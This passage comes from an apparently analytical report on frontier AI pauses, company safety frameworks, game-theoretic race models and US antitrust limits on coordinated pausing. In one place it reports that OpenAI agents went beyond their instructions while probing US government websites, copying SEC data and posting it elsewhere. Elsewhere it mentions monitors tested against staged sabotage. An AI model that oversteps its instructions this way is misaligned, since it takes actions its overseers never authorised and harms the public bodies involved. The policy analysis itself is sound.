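Most of the frameworks describe how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, but they are much vaguer about when it would have to stop. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing, and that all twelve score below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. Such clauses protect a careful company from being undercut, but if every company has one, a single careless release can allow all of them to loosen their safeguards.

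xAI shows how little a threshold may count for when a model reaches it. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for hacking skill. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded them, and the final framework, which followed in August, left them out. The company had never adopted the draft as its policy, so it broke no formal promise. It also released Grok 4 without the usual document on the model's test results, although it had committed to sharing them.

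SaferAI's scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company can score well while ignoring its promises, or score badly because it has written little about its good practices. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined companies' conduct. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

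The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, for an average of 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but this is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds.)

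These scores measure only publicly visible conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security, so a zero may mean only that the company did not disclose what it did. A company also gets full credit for things it would have done without any promise. Wang and colleagues had no way to separate these from things companies did because of the commitments, so their study can't show that the commitments changed anybody's behaviour. They recommend that companies report after six months what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

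### Restraint in 2026

None of these studies covers the autumn of 2026, when companies held back more than their written promises had led people to expect. OpenAI halted training twice in three months. The first halt followed the July incident, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources to safety. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Within hours the company paused training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards"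 and that it expected to pause again.

A few days later, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

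On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

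As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of something like an if-then commitment. OpenAI had a test, the model did badly on it, and the company held the model back. The other decisions did not follow from a published threshold. OpenAI paused in response to incidents. Anthropic held back a training run because it decided at the time that its next model needed a higher standard than the company then met. It had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, and no other promise required it to hold back the run.

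Outsiders can't easily tell how much either company gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be such a flagrant deception that an insider would expose it. That is plausible for an outright lie, but less so for a pause that fell partly in a natural gap in pretraining, because employees might not regard that as a deception.

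### How much time the delays bought

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and gets a median delay of only two to three days in dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because Anthropic kept doing research. Its researchers will have better methods in January than they had in November, so the later run should produce a better model.

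These two judgments are compatible. Amodei is thinking of the commercial race, in which a company can lose customers for six weeks if its model is six weeks late. Lifland is measuring how soon AI becomes dangerous, which depends more on the pace of research. So a pause that lets research continue does more to hurt the company's business than to delay the danger.

The number of days is also a poor measure of whether the delay achieves its stated purpose. If Anthropic starts training in January with much better protection against theft, the delay will have succeeded even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as early as before. The same would be true of a delay under a baseline. The announcement did not set a standard that outsiders could check, so Anthropic's embedded evaluators will have to judge whether its security is much better by January.

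The 14-day wait is shorter than the six-week delay but may achieve more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Both estimates use the same model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other.

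Critics who want development to stop consider these commitments trivial. Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the November announcement, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

### What a promise made alone can do

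Amodei's answer to such critics is the "race to the top". To encourage it, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. The history of the frameworks offers some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs after Anthropic did, and some legislatures have since made such documents compulsory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the effect is real but doubts that it outweighs the harm, because Anthropic has to race to set an example as a leading developer, which makes the others race too. Mowshowitz also considers even the best current practice badly inadequate. Recruits may also praise the practices they think their new employer wants praised.

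The practices that have spread furthest, such as publishing a framework, are easy to adopt. Anthropic's example also included a promise to pause, which was harder to keep. The company dropped that promise, citing rivals who were pressing ahead regardless. The best-known case of a company giving up a lead predates the frameworks. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic decided not to release a powerful model it had built, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic had made no public promise to hold the model back, and no rival followed its example.

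The evidence supports premise 4 as it stands, with the emphasis on "reliably". Companies do sometimes wait alone, but they have mostly done so after an embarrassing failure or for a period they expected to be short. Their written promises have been a poor guide to when they would wait. Anthropic's promise to stop now survives only as one sentence in Amodei's November essay. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This still has the form of an if-then commitment, but its only condition is what the company believes.

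That makes it hard for a competitor to respond. A developer willing to wait if its rivals also wait needs to know in advance that they will, for how long, and what would make them start again. Anthropic announced its delay on the last day of the month in which training was due to begin, so a rival that wanted to match the delay could not have planned for it.

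## Why a company seldom waits alone

A company deciding whether to wait has to guess what its rivals will do, because its own best choice may depend on theirs. Game theory studies such choices. Two of its simplest models, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, show that companies can fail to wait for different reasons, which need different remedies.

### Two companies and two games

Suppose two companies have each built a model that still lacks an important safeguard. Each can wait until the safeguard is ready or ship the model now. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to a company after allowing for the risk of an accident.

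| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 each | 3 each |
| One ships and the other waits | 4 for shipping, 0 for waiting | 2 for shipping, 0 for waiting |
| Both ship | 1 each | 1 each |

The games differ only in what a company gets by shipping while its rival waits. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival waits gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If the rival ships, the company gets 1 by shipping and 0 by waiting. Shipping is better either way, so both companies ship and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Both companies shipping is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither company can do better by changing only its own.

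In the stag hunt, a company whose rival waits gets 3 by waiting and only 2 by shipping, perhaps because customers avoid the only carelessly made product on the market. It is therefore an equilibrium for both companies to wait, but also for both to ship, since a company that waits while its rival ships gets nothing.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition for when cooperating makes sense. If p is the probability that the rival waits, a company should wait when

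p × (both wait) + (1 − p) × (wait alone) > p × (ship alone) + (1 − p) × (both ship)

In the stag hunt this becomes 3p > 2p + (1 − p), which is true when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma it becomes 3p > 4p + (1 − p). The right-hand side is always larger by 1, so no amount of trust makes waiting worthwhile.

Assurance is therefore enough in the stag hunt. If an inspector can convince each company that the other is probably waiting, both will wait, and nobody has to punish anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that is certain its rival will wait still does best by shipping, so it takes a penalty to change its choice. A fine of 2 for shipping while the rival waits would cut the company's payoff from 4 to 2. That turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, so the companies would need assurance as well. If the fine applies to any company that ships, even when its rival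 ships too, waiting is always the best choice. Minimum capital rules for banks work roughly this way.

### Which game developers are playing

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. These are the preferences of a company in a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to make the same statement, because it gains if its rivals believe it and wait.

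*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is not in the interest of any major developer or country, partly because the winner may not be able to dominate the losers. If this is right, those who race have misjudged their own interests, and better information might stop them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which competitors undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. A company that considers losing the race as bad as a catastrophe has little reason to slow down to avoid one.

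A company may also become more willing to wait alone as AI becomes more dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Above that range, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by holding back even against a rival that always races.

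The middle range of danger runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. Here α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1. If safety progress speeds up to g = 0.8, the range falls to 0.2 to 0.4, so the firms can sustain pacing at a much lower level of danger. Danger here means only the loss of the firms' own profits. If a disaster would mostly hurt other people, the firms might keep racing long after the public wanted them to slow down.

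Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, name five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, the p in the formula above. The other four concern the payoffs: a larger gain if everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller advantage from exploiting a rival that cooperates, and a larger shared loss if nobody does. In the invented games, the advantage from exploiting a cooperative rival distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt.

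Liability, regulation and well-informed customers all reduce the advantage of doing less safety work to move faster. Drug companies also want to be first to market, but Askell and colleagues think they most likely avoid a race to the bottom on safety because they bear more of the cost of their failures. AI developers bear less of that cost because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the people it might harm never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay. The advantage also grows when the leading companies are closely matched, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to change who is ahead.

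Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to cooperate, since a company that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. This can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress makes development more like a game that companies play once, because a company that gets ahead may never have to face its rivals as equals again. If AI is now speeding up its own development, as Amodei and METR believe, companies may have fewer rounds left to build trust.

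### A race between many teams

The two games leave out how far ahead each company is and how much safety it gives up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both in a model of n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

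Once a team wins, only its own precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n on average. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals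 the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The probability of a disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams, n, and their hostility, e. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, so each has less to lose by cutting them.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

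| Teams | Hostility (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams nearly always makes matters worse. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

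### When knowledge makes the race more dangerous

In every row of the table, teams that know more run a greater risk, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting its precautions would change the result, which a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell.

Suppose hostility is 1 and the two best teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0. The weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.4 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.4, the weaker team would have to drop to zero, where disaster is certain, so it has nothing to gain. The leader therefore chooses 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 1.3, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk would be 90%.

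This result is a problem for anyone who wants companies to publish their progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they released their loss curves. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and in the model, public knowledge does the most harm when companies are that close.

The result depends on the team with the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race. In their model of two rival states, a higher score makes winning more likely, and a number m determines how much more likely. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge unless m is high. In their worked example, the two are equally risky at about m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. If luck matters more than that, states gain less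 by cutting corners against a close rival, and they benefit from finding out when they are far apart.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US hurried to build its own. By 1961 the US had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Better information might have prevented this part of the arms race. But the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which gave the US accurate information about a close rival, made the US speed up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the theory but can't test it, because they were chosen to fit it.

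Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues, because hidden progress makes cheating more rewarding. Suppose two firms have agreed to develop only as fast as safety improves, but each sees the other's progress only when a model is deployed, after a delay of L. A cheating firm can build a lead of (1 − g)L before the other responds, where g is the rate of safety improvement as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed. In the middle range of danger, pacing that survives a short delay may fail under a long one. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, who could reveal internal progress before deployment.

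The two papers disagree because they describe different situations. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once and has no agreement to keep, so it uses news about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond to each other and use information to catch cheating. Developers therefore have some reason to be careful about publishing how far along they are until they have an agreement, when they need to see whether the others are keeping to it. An evaluator could partly meet both needs by confirming that a company is below an agreed limit without revealing how far below.

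*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that immediately share everything they learn about making AI more capable. In the model, no company can get ahead, so they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Publishing methods in practice falls well short of this, because it happens late and leaves out private research. It also helps foreign rivals, an effect the model omits.

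### Spending safety on speed

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors found in a model that competing companies may use better safety methods to build more capable systems instead of safer ones. Safety research may therefore not offer a way out of the race, even though companies should be more willing to adopt precautions that take less time. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model.

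Suppose a company's model has a 10% risk of serious failure, and a new technique halves the risk at every level of performance. The company could keep the same performance and reduce the risk to 5%, or it could build a more capable model that brings the risk back to 10%. If its rivals build more capable models, the company will feel pressure to do the same. They would then all have better models, but none would have gained on the others and the public would be no safer.

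Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. Cyclists who ride faster because they wear helmets usually lose only part of the helmet's benefit, but Modeling Cooperation explains that competition between companies can cancel the entire benefit of a safety improvement. In theory, total risk can even rise, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

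The effect disappears when companies already develop as fast as they can. They can't respond to a safety improvement by speeding up, so any improvement reduces the risk. A small safety breakthrough may therefore do more good among reckless companies than among moderately careful ones, which have been holding back and can now go faster.

Gan estimates the size of the effect for three competing companies. If safety research became 25% more productive and no company changed its speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by putting more of their computing power into making AI more capable, so the risk falls only to 66%. When the improvement is larger and the companies can still speed up, their response cancels up to about a third of the reduction in risk. On these figures, safety research is well worth doing, but it reduces risk by less than its developers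 might expect.

Risk compensation also affects how to word a baseline. If developers only have to use a particular safeguard, they can offset its benefit by taking more risk elsewhere. A limit on total risk prevents this, provided that somebody can measure that risk.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan also uses the model to compare one company that waits alone with a rule that binds everyone. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work behind AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three companies race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they choose a common speed that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

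Suppose one company slows to the common speed and the other two choose their own. Those two also slow down somewhat, cutting research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, because they have one fewer competitor to beat. In this model, the risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. The company that waits gives up most of its chance of leading the industry, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk.

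The reason companies race so hard is that each accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of receiving profits later, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a company acting alone would wait a month only if that reduced the danger by about 8.3%. Companies that decide together would wait a month for a reduction of only 0.25%. The lone company requires more because it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates and hopes to take the winner's share from its rivals.

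These results describe one scenario and are not a forecast. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that racing companies devote half their computing power to research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the 8.3% falls to 1.7%, which is still about seven times what the companies would require if they decided together.

### How the models compare with events

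In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead reports that no company paused. He says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

The letter's failure fits the stag hunt, since the letter gave the companies no way to check on each other. It fits the prisoner's dilemma equally well, since the letter carried no penalty. The companies may also have seen too little danger in the models of 2023 to want a pause even if everyone joined. Because the letter lacked both assurance and penalties, its failure doesn't show which one was needed.

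By September 2026, the heads of several rival companies had publicly agreed that development should slow. ABC News pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. A company about to sell shares has a particular reason to fear falling behind, so the companies still had an incentive to race even though their leaders agreed about the danger.

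*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some insight into how people react to that fear. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous move, which gives some support to assurance because it suggests that people's caution depends partly on whether their rivals are careful. The participants were not running companies, though, and had far less at stake.

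Amodei's "race to the top" is an attempt to change the payoffs without a law. If careful companies attract better recruits, more customers and better press coverage, they lose less by waiting. In the invented prisoner's dilemma, shipping is always worth 1 more than waiting, so a reward of more than 1 for waiting would end the race. Amodei's evidence comes mainly from recruiting, though he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

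In the best recent example, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News. But giving evaluators laptops and office space hardly slows a company down. A company that holds back a model can lose its lead, and Amodei has not shown that recruits and customers would reward the company enough to make up for that loss. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that the reward was too small for Anthropic.

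Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, but adds that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, so wanting to set one is a poor reason to compete for first.

### Developers outside the agreement

Even a perfect agreement among the leading companies would not bind everyone. AISI's finding that two open-weight models, both from Chinese developers, had matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier gives a rough idea of how long the others could wait. If the members of an agreement slow down to a fraction f of their normal speed, and outsiders continue at that normal speed, the outsiders close a gap of L months in

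L/(1 − f) months

If the members had a lead of four to seven months and halted completely, outsiders would catch up in that time. If the members continued at half speed, it would take 8 to 14 months, and at three-quarters speed 16 to 28 months. A moderate slowdown can therefore last much longer than a pause before the members lose their lead. But it delays their progress less each month, and in this simple calculation the total delay by the time outsiders catch up is the same.

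The true limit could be longer. Leading companies have unreleased models, so their lead may be greater than a comparison of released models suggests. Outsiders also learn from the leaders' products and would probably slow down somewhat if those products stopped improving. But the figure covers only hacking, and the gap may be smaller for other skills.

Some current proposals fit within these estimates. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait after every new frontier model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months, which is at the lower end of the estimates for the gap. The slowdown that Lifland considers necessary to make the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than the gap allows unless China takes part.

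Once outsiders catch up, how much waiting helps depends on the harm. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, holding back an equally capable closed model does little to prevent misuse. Waiting can still keep a company from losing control of its own system, but it can't stop an outsider from losing control of theirs.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but he favours limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. ABC News quotes him as arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and points out that the US has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills in Congress for this purpose, including one on AI chip security.

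The time available also depends on how well developers protect their own work. An outsider that stole a leading company's model weights would catch up at once, however far behind it had been, so a company that plans to wait has to secure its models first.

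## Agreements between companies, and competition law

The fifth premise holds only if companies that are willing to wait together can lawfully agree on terms and then keep to them. A handful of companies could reach an agreement sooner than a legislature could pass a law. In the United States, however, the terms that would make such an agreement work are also the most likely to bring lawsuits.

### What the terms have to cover

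In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic also wants each developer to be able to verify that the others have stopped. If companies face a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also needs a penalty for breach, because each company gains by cheating even if it fully trusts its rivals.

Suppose several developers agree to halt if a monitor catches less than 99% of staged sabotage. They then have to define which activities must stop. A developer that stops a training run but continues its research delays dangerous capabilities very little, as Lifland estimated for Anthropic's six-week postponement. The developers might therefore have to restrict some research as well.

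To lift the halt, the developer might have to pass a test on a new set of staged cases. A fixed end date would be simpler, but the developer could then wait for the date without fixing anything. The condition also has to be one that developers know how to meet.

The choice of judge matters most in borderline cases. If a monitor catches 296 of 300 staged cases (98.7%), its developer will want to call that close enough and its rivals a failure, so an outsider should decide. The other members also need to see that the developer has stopped building more capable systems, perhaps through embedded evaluators or records of its chip use.

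As a penalty, each member could leave a deposit with a third party and lose it for cheating. If cheating is worth G to a company and inspectors catch it with probability q, a deposit of D deters it only if

q × D > G

If cheating is worth $2 billion and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit has to exceed $4 billion. If they have a 90% chance, about $2.2 billion is enough.

### Coordinated pausing

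Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett the most developed proposal for a joint pause. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause development of similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the danger.
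5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, a failed test stops everybody with a similar model, whereas company safety frameworks affect only the company that ran the test. If one model can suddenly help someone make a biological weapon, models of similar strength at other companies probably can too, or soon will be able to. The developer that reports the danger also doesn't fall behind its competitors, so it has less reason to hide a bad result.

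The drawback of a joint scheme is that a false alarm at one developer stops all of them. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, and each test has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%. Under separate frameworks, each company would have only about an 8% chance of being stopped by one. A joint scheme therefore needs a quick way to review failures.

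The scheme has several versions, which differ in how firmly the developers commit themselves. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, and the only penalty for not pausing is bad publicity. In the formal version, the developers sign an agreement that obliges them all to pause.

In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests, judges the results, and triggers the pauses. The auditor can see whether each company has stopped, and it could tell the others to pause without revealing how far ahead the failing model was.

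### The Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. If three cement makers agreed to close their plants every Friday, cement would become scarcer and more expensive, and the agreement would be illegal even if its purpose was to give workers rest.

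In a coordinated pause, competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead warns that a court might treat it as an agreement to limit output and hold it illegal per se.

Courts make some exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered the arguments for a limit on televised college football games because teams cannot hold a competition without some agreement among themselves, but it still struck the limit down. AI developers would have trouble using the same argument, since they can build models without an agreement to stop.

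Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. A defendant therefore cannot argue that competition itself is too dangerous for its industry.

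Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly affect people who are not parties to any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient towards pauses triggered by a failed test. The distinction is imperfect, though, because a badly engineered bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer.

A company's lawyers may advise against signing a safety agreement even if they expect to win in court. A case could last years, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for the entire sum, so if customers proved losses of $1 billion, a single company might have to pay $3 billion. A federal administration that supports the agreement can't prevent these lawsuits, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue on their own.

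### Why an effective pause is legally riskier

Felstead's central point is that the features that make a pause effective also help to prove an illegal agreement.

| Feature | Why a pause needs it | What a plaintiff could argue |
|---|---|---|
| A firm commitment | Each company can rely on the others to stop | The companies have an agreement, which Section 1 requires |
| A duty to notify rivals | Other developers learn when to stop | Competitors told each other about unreleased products |
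| Verification | Secret work comes to light | Competitors policed each other's output |
| A penalty | Cheating no longer pays | Competitors punished a company for producing more |

A cartel needs the same features, since each member profits by secretly selling more than its share. Judges have more than a century of experience recognising these features. A deposit might not work as a penalty, because courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law.

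The versions of coordinated pausing therefore carry different risks. If each developer decides for itself, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but Anthropic says a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. The version with a shared auditor is easier to defend because the companies do not contract with each other, though one company's failed test still reduces another's output.

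Public offers to pause may also carry some legal risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons. On a call with investors, Valassis's chief executive had described terms for ending a price war, and the FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. A developer that announces exactly when it would pause if its rivals did the same is doing something similar, although for a very different purpose.

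Minimum safety requirements could carry less legal risk under competition law than a pause. If each developer has to stop only until its own model meets a safety standard, the agreement resembles a product standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. A shared limit on how capable models may become, such as the one OpenAI proposed in November, is harder to defend because competitors would be agreeing on how good their products can be.

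In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. But the Commission did not object to the companies standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. AI developers who agree on minimum safeguards would therefore be wise to state that any of them may do more, which would also make them less likely to treat the minimum as a limit.

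### Remedies

The easiest remedy is guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department, which in 2024 withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead reports that the two agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and that they have received several requests to protect cooperation on AI safety. In new guidelines, the agencies could describe when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. But the guidelines would not bind judges, states or private plaintiffs.

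Congress could go further with a narrow exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 is a partial precedent. Courts judge joint research ventures registered under it by the rule of reason, and the companies involved are liable only for actual damages rather than triple. The act could help developers study alignment together, but it does not cover agreements that restrict the sale of products, so an agreement to pause would need a new law. Felstead wants any such protection to include conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

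Felstead thinks the cleanest remedy is a law requiring companies to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. But Felstead considers this the least likely remedy in the near term.

However, antitrust law does not fully explain why companies have not agreed to a joint pause. They have discussed common standards and signed a joint accord despite it, and outsiders cannot tell whether they left out a promise to stop because of legal advice or commercial interest. A clear exemption would help settle the question, because companies could no longer cite the law as a reason for not agreeing.

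### Standards without a referee

Staff at frontier developers acted before most of their employers did. In their July letter, they asked for pacing tools that could help companies see whether rivals comply with an agreement, but they did not set out the terms of one.

In the same month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body would also be able to slow the industry if necessary. FINRA is the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

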